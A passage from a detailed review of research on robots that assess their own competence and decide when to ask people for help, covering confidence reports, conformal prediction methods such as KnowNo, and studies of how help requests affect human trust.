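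In an online study, people preferred this robot to robots without these abilities. But they may not make better decisions about when to use a robot, even if they prefer it. The dance demonstration had no user study, so it didn't test people's decisions either.

### Reports that change during the task

A confidence report given before the task can soon be out of date, but a constantly changing display would require the person to keep watching it. Event-triggered reports, which the robot sends only after something unexpected happens, are a compromise.

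*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes ten demonstrations with a real Jackal robot. Each time, someone put a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, reassessed its chances and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor then steered it round the box with a game controller and handed back control. The robot reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and drove to the goal.

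The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly what the reports meant, and the researchers had not given the robot a way to drive round obstacles. The demonstrations therefore show that the reports can arrive at useful moments, but not that an ordinary operator would respond to them correctly. Israelsen and colleagues overstate the paper's evidence by listing it among studies of human participants with similar findings. The paper calls for full studies with human subjects.

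*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes such a study, in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot while they also had other tasks to do, but its short description gives no results. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, extended the method to an uncrewed aircraft. They measured the computing resources it used and whether the scores tracked changes in the aircraft's abilities, but only discussed how to present the scores to people. The experimental evidence on how reports affect decisions therefore comes mainly from people working with simulated robots or other software on a screen.

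### Approving a delivery truck

The largest of these experiments comes from Brett Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis and uses the delivery truck and the motorcycle gang. Israelsen recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant saw 40 delivery problems and decided whether to send the truck or cancel the trip. Depending on their group, they saw a report of the outcome score, the solver quality, both or neither. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little if they cancelled, and lost a lot if the gang caught the truck.

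According to Israelsen and Ahmed, participants who had either or both reports scored much higher than those who had neither. The reports raised trust less than they raised scores, and made almost no difference to how long people took to decide. Israelsen and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the group with both reports did significantly better than the other groups.

Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of calibration. The task was difficult and participants saw how the truck performed, so they had no reason to trust it much more just because it issued reports. This is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing trust with success on each kind of map, which an average trust rating doesn't do. The scores are better evidence, because sending every truck would have led to heavy losses.

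The experiment gave the reports a good chance to be useful, because participants had little other information besides the map and couldn't drive the truck themselves or take over halfway. Someone watching a NAO cross a room has more information and more ways to step in.

### Driving between craters

Conlon and colleagues gave their participants more control. They recruited 155 people, also through Mechanical Turk, to get a simulated robot across a grid. At any time, participants could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already been. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself.

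Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. If the robot had a chance p of reaching the goal by itself, leaving it alone was worth 5p points on average. Aborting at once left 2 points, so it was better than leaving the robot alone if p was below 0.4. If driving ten squares by hand made success certain, it left 4 points and was better than leaving the robot alone if p was below 0.8. Participants therefore had good reason to want to know p.

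Every participant did some tasks with reports and some without. For the tasks with reports, the researchers assigned each person to one of two arms. In the informed arm, the robot used its simulations to choose one of five labels, such as "good confidence". In the random arm, it chose the label at random. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove. Some robots followed a good plan, while others followed it only half the time and otherwise chose moves at random. Participants didn't know which kind they had.

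Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none (χ² = 19.8, p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard formula gives only about 0.15 for their 904 tasks. The test also treats each task as independent, although each person did several, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

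Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the reports how difficult a task was. Under the bonus rules, aborting a task with a three in ten chance of success was better than risking the robot driving into a crater. Counting only completed trips would not have shown this benefit.

The informed reports may also have been less accurate than their name suggests. As the paper describes the method, the robot simulated the good plan, so a robot that made half its moves at random would have reported too much confidence. If so, the experiment may understate the effect of accurate reports.

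Informed reports did not significantly raise participants' self-rated trust. One-tailed tests, which can detect only a rise, gave p-values of 0.06 for ratings of the robot's capability and 0.25 for ratings of its reliability. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values. Better driving had a much larger effect, raising both ratings by about one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that participants rated the robot's driving and ignored how well it assessed itself.

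### Who did the driving

The researchers also measured trust by what participants did. Their measure, control proportion, compares the number of moves the robot made with the number the participant made:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The score runs from −1, when the participant makes every move, to 1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the score is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

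Participants left more of the driving to the robot when it reported more confidence. Across both arms, the proportion of control given to the robot was significantly lower after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "fair", "good" and "very good" ones. Within the informed arm, it was lower after the two bad reports than after the two good ones. Participants let the robot do some of the driving even after bad reports.

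People seem to have treated "fair" as permission to go ahead. That could lead to the wrong choice in the box example, where "fair" includes cases when the person should carry the box themselves.

Control proportion doesn't show whether people took over in the right places. One participant might use six moves to steer round a crater and another might waste six on open ground, and both would score 0.6. The score can also rise because the robot drives badly. If the robot wandered and needed 44 moves instead of 24, the score would rise to 0.76, although the participant had still made six moves.

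In the random arm, reports were "good" or "very good" two times in five, whatever the ground was like. Yet Conlon and colleagues found that participants tended to follow reports whether or not they were accurate. Each set had only four tasks, so participants had little opportunity to learn how accurate the reports were. A match between reports and control proportion therefore shows that people use the reports, but whether they are right to do so depends on the reports' accuracy.

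Conlon and colleagues left the random arm out of their tests of outcomes and trust, so those tests don't show how much harm the random reports did. Without a direct comparison of the informed and random arms, the tests also can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing any label, which might by itself have made people more careful.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) reported in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* that the robot's self-assessments in an online navigation task improved performance, led to informed choices about when to let the robot drive, and increased trust. The finding on trust is stronger than in the other 2022 paper. But the same researchers ran both studies with a similar task, so this is weaker support than a replication by another group.

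### Trust in the machine and in its reports

Another laboratory found a large increase in trust, though with an image classifier instead of a robot. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people work with two classifiers that were each right 80% of the time. One used the probability it gave its chosen label as its confidence. The other got its confidence from a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. Participants saw the confidence score only afterwards.

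In the first round, eight participants rated their trust about 34% higher for the classifier with better self-assessment. They also made better decisions:

| Average per session of 50 images | Ordinary confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

A second round with eight more people gave similar results, with trust about 52% higher. All 16 were engineers and scientists at the company that developed the system, and all had experience with AI, so other users might respond differently.

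The two classifiers labelled images equally well, so participants had no reason to trust one's labels more than the other's, but they had reason to prefer a partner that asked for help at the right times. Trust in a machine's work can therefore differ from trust in its reports, and a single overall rating on a questionnaire combines the two. This may help explain why trust rose here but hardly changed in the crater experiment, where the questionnaire covered reliability and capability.

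The quality of the reports probably matters as well. Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 2021 study by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing a classifier's confidence did not increase trust. Warmsley's team thinks this was because Ingram's study used the same poor measure of confidence as their own weaker classifier.

### When a good report lowers trust

Better decisions don't require more trust on average. In the earlier example with two kinds of box, truthful reports change the person's beliefs as follows:

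| Type of box | Share of boxes | Belief in ability without a report | Belief with a truthful report | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within limits | 80% | 0.90 | 0.97 | Delegate |
| Beyond limits | 20% | 0.90 | 0.62 | Carry it oneself |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.90 | |

The average belief stays at 0.90, so a questionnaire about the robot's overall ability might show no change, even though the person used to carry every box and now delegates most of them.

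Now suppose the person starts out too trusting, putting the robot's ability at 0.95 for every box. With the earlier values for opportunity and willingness, they would delegate everything and gain about 5.1 points per box. Truthful reports lower their average belief to 0.90. They then carry the difficult boxes themselves, and their gain rises to about 6.9 points per box. Researchers who measured success by higher trust would count these reports as a failure.

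If truthful reports raise average trust, people must have underestimated the robot before. But flattering reports would raise trust too. To tell truthful reports from flattering ones, researchers need to record people's decisions about easy and difficult tasks separately, and whether the robot would have succeeded at each task. A useful trial for someone choosing an office robot would include several boxes it can't carry, to see whether its reports persuade people to carry those themselves.

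## Deciding when the robot should ask for help

A confidence report leaves the person to work out what to do about it. If the NAO reports "bad confidence" about the box, the person doesn't know whether to answer a question, look something up or carry the box themselves. With a help request, the robot asks for the specific help it needs. To make a useful request, it has to identify what it lacks and assess whether the help is worth the interruption.

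### What the robot lacks

| What is wrong | Example | What the robot should request |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | The person said "the table", but the room has two | An answer to a question |
| A fact is missing | The robot doesn't know what the box weighs | Information, if it can't find out for itself |
| The skill is lacking | The box is too wide for the robot's hands | A correction or a takeover |

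A robot that asks for the wrong kind of help wastes the person's time. If the box is too wide for the robot to carry, asking "Which table?" only delays the person, who will have to carry it anyway. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a robot that questions the user until the instruction is clear and then acts. Neither step suits a robot that understands the instruction but can't do the task.

Ambiguity and missing facts are easy to confuse because both leave the robot unsure what to do. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish them by where the missing information can be found. Only the person knows which table they meant, but the robot can often find a missing fact by looking again. Liu and Yang tested this with a camera on a robot arm in nine tabletop scenes. In two scenes the requested object was out of view, and only the robot that moved its camera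 found it. Robots that kept the camera still could only ask about objects they had already seen.

In other scenes, the person wanted a medicine but hadn't said which one, so the robot couldn't find out by looking. Looking still helped it ask a better question, because it could read the packages and offer the medicines by name instead of describing their colours. Each method had one trial per scene, so the experiment illustrates the distinction but doesn't measure how often it matters.

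Sometimes the robot should correct the person instead of asking a question. In an example from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a person tells a robot to open a window that is already open, and the robot should point this out. A robot may also need a skill to answer a question of fact. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) gives the example of asking a robot what is inside a box in the living room when the robot has no way to get into the box.

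### What an answer is worth

The robot should ask for help when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the loss from taking up the helper's time. Suppose the NAO is 70% sure that the person meant the left table. Delivering the box to the wrong table is a loss of 4, because the person has to move it themselves, and asking a question is a loss of 1. Guessing loses 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average, so the robot should ask. At 80% it would lose only 0.8, so it should go ahead without asking. If the person is on the phone and an interruption is a loss of 3, the robot should never ask which of two tables they meant, since even a 50% guess loses only 2 on average.

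*Value of Information* (2026) states the rule for any number of questions. The program calculates how good its best action is now and, for each question, how good its best action would be on average after hearing the answer. A question's net value is the improvement minus a penalty for asking. The program asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

The robot can also start the job and let the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares this with asking first. If redirecting the NAO on its way to the wrong table carries a penalty of 2, setting off at 70% confidence has an average penalty of 0.6, which is better than asking. This doesn't work for mistakes the person can't undo, such as dropping the microscope.

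*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a simpler rule. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is highest just after a question, which prevents the robot from asking several in a row. But the rule measures uncertainty by entropy, which depends only on how evenly the probabilities are spread and not on how much damage a wrong guess would do, such as misplacing a pencil or breaking a microscope.

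### Helpers who make mistakes

The table example assumes that the person's answer is always right. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out the rule for an imperfect helper. In their simulation, a robot has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The helper names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the average costs are:

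- acting = 11 − 10p
- asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking for help and relying on its own diagnosis are equally good choices for the robot when the diagnosis has a probability p = 0.59 of being right, so the robot should ask if p is lower. If the penalty for asking is only 1, the threshold rises to 0.82. If the penalty is 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna give the robot a third choice, consulting another of its own sensors. When an object slipped out of the gripper, their best program for diagnosing the cause from camera images was right about 55% of the time, while one that used force measurements was right 99% of the time. A robot that is right 40% of the time would lose 5.4 on average by asking. With the force program, it would lose about 1.1 on average, plus any penalty for reading the sensor. The simulation's design partly explains the gap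 between the programs, because the causes were grip force, weight and friction, which a camera can't measure directly.

The rule needs a trustworthy value for p, and the six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't provide one. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether a diagnosis was correct, and they asked for help roughly as often when the penalty for asking was four times as high. In half of the combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, moving the answer "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start cut its use from at least 78% to at most 6%. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead of the model's confidence.

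Helpers also vary in how much they can do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict how much progress an exploring robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. The program learned from 134 simulated missions, and most of its requests came when it predicted little progress alone and a lot after intervention. A robot would therefore tend not to ask for help if it was stuck where a person couldn't free it.

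They tested the program on Spot, a four-legged robot, with 20 people who also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had found. Each person supervised three ten-minute missions:

| When the robot asked | Requests per mission | Area explored |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 569 m² |
| When it stopped moving or finding new areas | 17.0 | 596 m² |
| When the program expected help to be useful | 10.7 | 678 m² |

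Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned requests, though their trust did not differ significantly. The comparison with fixed rules doesn't show how much of the benefit came from predicting the person's usefulness and how much came from better predictions about the robot. Jiang and colleagues tested these separately in simulation, and adding both predictions worked better overall than adding either one.

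### Conformal prediction

Many robots now get their plans from language models, which assign each option a probability that may be badly wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the model's performance on past cases to turn these probabilities into a list of options with a known chance of including the right one.

Suppose the NAO has 19 past requests for which someone has recorded the correct option, and the person will accept a 10% chance that the correct option is missing from the list. The robot's program then takes these steps:

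1. For each past request, it looks up the probability it gave to the correct option and subtracts this from 1. The result is a score that is high when the program did badly. If it gave the correct table a probability of 0.85, the score is 0.15.
2. It sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It multiplies the number of cases plus one by the desired success rate, and rounds up if necessary. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so it takes the 18th smallest score. Suppose this is 0.72.
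4. For a new request, it keeps every option with a score of 0.72 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.28.

The number of options left determines what the robot does:

| Left table | Right table | None of these | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Left table | Acts |
| 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | Both tables | Asks which table |
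| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.86 | None of these | Requests intervention |

This works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 20 are sorted. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the correct option is on the list. This holds even if the program's probabilities are inaccurate.

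A smaller error budget requires more cases. With 19 cases, the smallest budget that works is 5%, and the program then uses the largest score. A 1% budget requires at least 99 cases. With only 19, the program would need the 20th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask for help every time.

The method also ignores how much a question would inconvenience the person. If the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.29, the robot asks which table, even if the person is on the phone and the robot would guess under the cost rule. Someone has to choose the error budget with that inconvenience in mind.

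### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. In its system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If conformal prediction keeps only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or supplies the right action if it is missing.

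If each of three independent steps in a job has a 90% chance of including the right option, all three include it only 73% of the time. To make the guarantee cover the whole job, Ren and colleagues give each past job a single score, based on the step where the model had least confidence in the correct option.

In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. The researchers ran 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, asking for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method, which added options until their total probability passed a fixed threshold, had about the same success rate but needed help at 72% of the steps. Without help, the robot completed 38% of the tasks.

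In the second experiment, in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and Ren and colleagues state that it assumes the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. In the box case, KnowNo could establish which table the person meant and still choose a plan that requires the robot to carry a box it can't hold.

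### Letting the robot admit that it lacks the skill

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, starts from movements that the robot's controller can produce instead of plans written in words:

1. The controller proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show next, predicts the result of each sequence.
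3. A vision-language model describes each result in words, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The program merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above".
4. The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction decides which to keep.

If only "none of the above" remains, the robot has no movement that would do the job, so it asks a person to take over. It later uses the person's corrections to improve its controller. If several options remain, it asks a question, updates the instruction with the answer and checks again.

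Yuan and colleagues also changed two details of the calibration. When several options suit an instruction, KnowNo guarantees only that at least one is on the list, while the new method aims to include them all, so that the robot asks the person instead of guessing. The model also first lists what the person might mean, then judges each result against each meaning. If someone says "my dominant-hand side" and all ten movements go to the right, the model has to allow for the person being left-handed. Without this step, the model tended to be overconfident or to ask for help too often.

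They tested the method on a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes, and on a simulated arm that placed a nut on a peg. The target was 85%. They used 80 instructions for calibration and 40 for testing. Half of the instructions in each set were ambiguous.

One baseline, a similar system without calibration called Forewarn, raised the basic controller's success rate on the cup task by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for the ambiguous instructions, and learning from the person's corrections added 15 more. The final success rate across both kinds of instruction was 85%.

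The other baselines decide differently when a person should take over. With HG-DAgger, a person watches and steps in whenever they see fit. EnsembleDAgger runs several versions of the controller and asks for help when they disagree. The researchers measured human effort as the share of each run's steps in which a person intervened:

| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
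| Cup into bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut onto peg (simulated) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger asked most often because its versions can propose different ways to grasp a cup even when every proposed grasp would work. Policy steering's small advantage over HG-DAgger on the block task is less convincing, because a question counts as only one step of intervention. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, the robot asks one question in half of its runs, and answering takes as much effort as ten steps of control. The rate for policy steering would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.07, above HG-DAgger's. But the measure also leaves out the time a person using HG-DAgger spends watching, which is probably the larger omission.

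The 85% success rate matches the target, but 40 trials are too few to confirm it, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. On the real arm, the test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, which made the test easier than ordinary use. Success rates on the other two tasks were somewhat below the target.

The method assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate, which Yuan and colleagues name as a limitation. A wrong prediction, like those in the earlier simulations that used the wrong weight for a box of books, could make the robot go ahead without asking.

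### Learning the moment to ask

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may fail gradually, for example when its hand drifts away from a box, without ever choosing between named options. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) looks for signs of this in the model's output. The robot's model, π₀-FAST, generates each short stretch of movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates text. For every token, INSIGHT records four measures of uncertainty, including how widely the model spread probability across the possible tokens. A small network is used to determine from the whole series of measurements whether the robot should ask for help before making the movement.

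In one version, the network learned from examples in which an expert had marked every step where the robot's chosen movement would not advance the task. The other version used only whether each run succeeded, which is much easier to record but doesn't show where the run started to go wrong.

The researchers compared both with conformal prediction, which they set to miss no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. It used one uncertainty value for each step instead of the whole series. The test covered 160 runs by a real arm in a toy kitchen. The published averages imply that about 27 steps in 100 needed help, which gives roughly these results:

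| Method | Requests per 100 steps | Needed | Unneeded | Needed steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on marked steps | 26 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| INSIGHT, trained on whole runs | 6 | 5 | 1 | 22 |
| Conformal prediction | 68 | 22 | 46 | 5 |

Karli and colleagues describe conformal prediction as close to chance because it correctly judged whether the robot needed help at only 48% of steps, compared with 89% for the better version of INSIGHT. A robot that never asked for help would have been right at 73% of steps. Conformal prediction did meet its guarantee, missing fewer than one in five of the steps that needed help, but only by asking at two steps in three. It had to ask this often because the single uncertainty value barely distinguished steps that needed help from those that didn't.

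The result is therefore stronger evidence against that uncertainty value than against conformal prediction. A designer could apply conformal prediction to INSIGHT's own output, which separates the steps much better.

The version of INSIGHT trained without marked steps rarely interrupted a run that was going well, but it missed most of the steps that needed help. In runs that failed, it first asked at about the eighth step on average, while the version trained on marked steps asked at about the sixth. That delay could matter if the box is already slipping. The expert's marks are somewhat subjective, and they record only that the robot was making no progress, not whether a person could have helped.

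### More help or better timing?

A robot usually succeeds more often if a capable helper steps in more often, whatever the timing. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured this in simulation with DUET, a program that follows spoken-style directions through scanned buildings. It asked whenever conformal prediction left more than a set number of options, and a simulated helper always gave the right answer:

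| Rate of asking | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

These figures don't show how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments, so *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares its robot with one that gets expert help equally often but at random. Choosing when to ask made a difference, and using a learned predictor of uncertainty to choose worked better than using the spread of the model's own probabilities.

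*VLAConf* (2026) makes a similar comparison at help rates of about 10%, 20% and 30%, with an expert program taking over briefly when confidence is low. However, it selected the runs that would get help by looking at each whole run, while a working robot has to decide before it knows how the run will end.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee is an average over situations like those used for calibration. As in the earlier example with two kinds of box, the average can be 90% while the rate for the difficult ones is only 62%, and those are probably where the person would most like a guarantee.

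It is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 19 cases and a 10% budget, there is about an 8% chance that the cases collected will give a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99% sure of meeting the target. Labelling those cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

The guarantee no longer holds when the robot moves somewhere new. Feliren and colleagues calibrated in some buildings and tested in others. For whole routes, only one of their six combinations of program and dataset still met the target. For individual steps, their method kept the share of lists containing the right option above target, but the lists were longer. For DUET with a 10% allowed error rate, they averaged 6.7 options per step, compared with 2.6 for ordinary calibration, which missed the target. Lyu and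 colleagues' SentryVLA uses conformal prediction for its limit on how far a movement strays from a demonstrator's, and they claim that limit only for conditions like those they calibrated on.

When no option passes the threshold, which can happen when the list of options is long, the navigation system selects the most likely one. Because this leaves a single option, the system acts without asking for help, even though the program may have rated that option only slightly more likely than others.

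KnowNo's guarantee also requires the person helping to answer faithfully. Someone who picks the wrong table while talking on the phone can cause a failure that the calibration does not cover.

With a poorer language model, the robot still meets its guaranteed success rate but asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two letters on the list whatever the options were, the robot still chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, but the rate at which it asked for help rose from 67% to 86%. A robot could meet any such guarantee by keeping every option and asking every time, so a buyer comparing two robots with the same guaranteed success rate should also check how often each one asks.

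## What help requests do to trust and to the people asked

The rules for when a robot should ask for help treat an interruption as a fixed penalty. But a request can also change how much the person trusts the robot, and the delay it causes depends on how busy the person is and how many other robots are asking.

### Trust as a hidden state

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied how a robot's requests for help affect trust, using a simulated robot arm on wheels that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked its supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. If it tried, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt and take over. The robot succeeded at 97% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones, in which an obstacle blocked the direct path to the object.

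The team earned 3 points when the robot collected an object alone, 1 when the robot asked for help and 0 when the supervisor interrupted. The team lost 4 points when the robot failed.

The researchers model the supervisor's trust as either high or low. The robot can't observe which, so it stores a belief b, the probability that trust is high, and updates b after each object. The robot's decision problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which part of the situation is hidden.

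To estimate how trust changes, the researchers first had the robot ask at random, on 10% of easy tasks and 33% of hard ones. They recruited 39 students, who each supervised 71 attempts, and left out six who paid too little attention or didn't follow the instructions. For hard tasks, the other 33 gave these estimates:

| What happened | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
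|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| The robot failed, or the supervisor interrupted | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| The robot asked for help | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The new belief is b times the first chance plus (1 − b) times the second. If b is 0.5, a success raises it to 0.82, a help request raises it to about 0.57 and a failure lowers it to about 0.40. On easy tasks, successes and help requests left trust unchanged, while a failure turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time.

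Trust affects the score because supervisors with low trust interrupt more. On hard tasks, supervisors let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust, while a request for help is always worth 1. Under the best policy the researchers found, the robot never asks for help on easy tasks, and asks on hard ones when b is 0.73 or lower.

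At b = 0.73, an attempt and a request are worth almost exactly the same number of points on the current object. Avoiding immediate interruptions can therefore explain the policy, even if asking does not build trust for later.

### Does asking raise trust?

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help on a hard task can raise trust because the robot seems cautious. Their evidence is an estimated 0.13 chance that low trust becomes high after such a request, but the stated uncertainty is 0.17, so there may be no effect. The estimate is almost the same, at 0.12, after a failure or an interruption, and few people would expect failure to raise trust.

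The evidence that asking for help does no harm is stronger. When trust was already high, it stayed high after the robot asked for help with a hard task, with an uncertainty of only 0.06. A failed attempt would have put that trust at risk.

When trust is already low, the model estimates that a robot is more likely to restore it by trying the task than by asking for help. The supervisor lets the robot continue 43% of the time, it succeeds in 75% of those attempts, and a success restores trust 64% of the time. Including the small chance of recovery after a failure or interruption, trying restores trust about 29% of the time, more than twice the rate after a request. These estimates are also uncertain, but they suggest that a robot that always asks when trust is low misses its best chances to show what it can do.

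In a second experiment, 20 new participants worked with a robot that followed this trust-aware policy and with one that never asked for help. Each robot attempted 20 easy and 20 hard tasks. The analysis included 18 participants. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Average trust on a 14-question survey was 50.7 for the trust-aware robot and 44.9 for the other (p = 0.034).

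The comparison doesn't show that the robot has to track trust. The researchers chose a robot that never asks because, ignoring trust, they valued an attempt on a hard task at 1.02 points and a request at 1. Because the difference is so small, a robot that asked at random on some hard tasks would have been a reasonable alternative, and it would have shown whether the timing of requests mattered.

The 15-point gap is also larger than expected from the researchers' figures. By those figures, the robot that never asks should average about 76 points, and no policy could average more than about 81, even if nobody ever interrupted. Chance probably contributed to the gap.

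The rise in trust is also hard to interpret because several survey questions are about communication, such as how often the robot will "provide appropriate information". A robot that asks for help may deserve a better score on those questions without being any better at collecting objects.

### Supervisors with other work to do

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave supervisors a second task, keeping a cursor on a moving ball. Eleven participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each object. Average trust was 7.37 after a success, 7.03 after a request for help, 6.60 after a failure and 6.17 after the participant had interrupted.

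The researchers fitted a formula in which new trust equals 0.92 times old trust plus an amount that depends on what happened. The amount is 0.52 for a help request on a hard task and 0.26 for one on an easy task. Because the formula also removes 8% of the old trust each time, a request raises trust only if it was below 6.5 for a hard task or 3.25 for an easy one. Mangalindan and Srivastava take the positive amounts to mean that asking can increase trust. Someone at 7, close to the average rating, would move to 6.96 after a request on a hard task and 6.70 after one on an easy task, so asking roughly maintains trust on hard tasks and slightly lowers it on easy ones.

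Asking for help may also disrupt people less than attempting the task. A robot that asks stays still until the person is ready, so they can finish with the ball first, while a robot that attempts the task needs watching. The policy in this study asks for help on hard tasks when the person is doing badly with the ball or when trust is low. In a test with five people, the median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and the total number of interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The sample was small, and the scoring favoured requests because the robot lost no points while it waited, even though a robot waiting in a doorway, for example, would be in people's way.

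*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, the group's 2025 follow-up by Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, examines what a robot should tell people after a failed delivery. It includes no help requests, but it adds evidence about takeovers that people choose themselves. In a model based on 16 participants, high trust became low 86% of the time after someone chose to steer the robot by hand. The researchers point out that this choice probably reflects low trust already, so the takeover itself may not lower trust.

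### Asking passers-by

These supervisors had agreed to help, but a robot that moves around a building may have to ask whoever is nearby. Researchers use the term "symbiotic autonomy" for robots and people helping each other overcome their limitations. The best-known examples are the CoBots, office robots that Stephanie Rosenthal, Joydeep Biswas, Manuela Veloso and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The CoBots had no arms, so they asked people to press lift buttons and open doors. This help takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the robot.

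*To help or not to help a service robot* (2006) examined whether people would help Cero, a robot they had never encountered before. Cero fetched and carried objects for office workers with impaired movement, and sometimes needed a person to load or unload an object. People were willing to help to some degree, depending on the situation and how busy they were.

By contrast, *Who is Willing to Help Robots?*, by Vanzo, Riccio and colleagues, found that whether people were relaxing or working, or standing or sitting, made no significant difference to their willingness to help. In its two studies with university staff and students, willingness depended on known influences such as the distance between person and robot.

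The findings may be compatible, because someone can be sitting and idle, or standing and late for a meeting. A robot that needs help would probably do better to look for signs of hurry than to prefer people who are standing. Agreeing once to help an unfamiliar robot is weak evidence that someone will still agree after a month of requests at the same lift.

When a robot delivering a box asks a colleague in the corridor to open a door, the colleague loses time so that someone else can get the box sooner. If the robot's penalty for asking reflects only its user's time, the robot will ask passers-by too often.

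### Paid helpers for driverless cars

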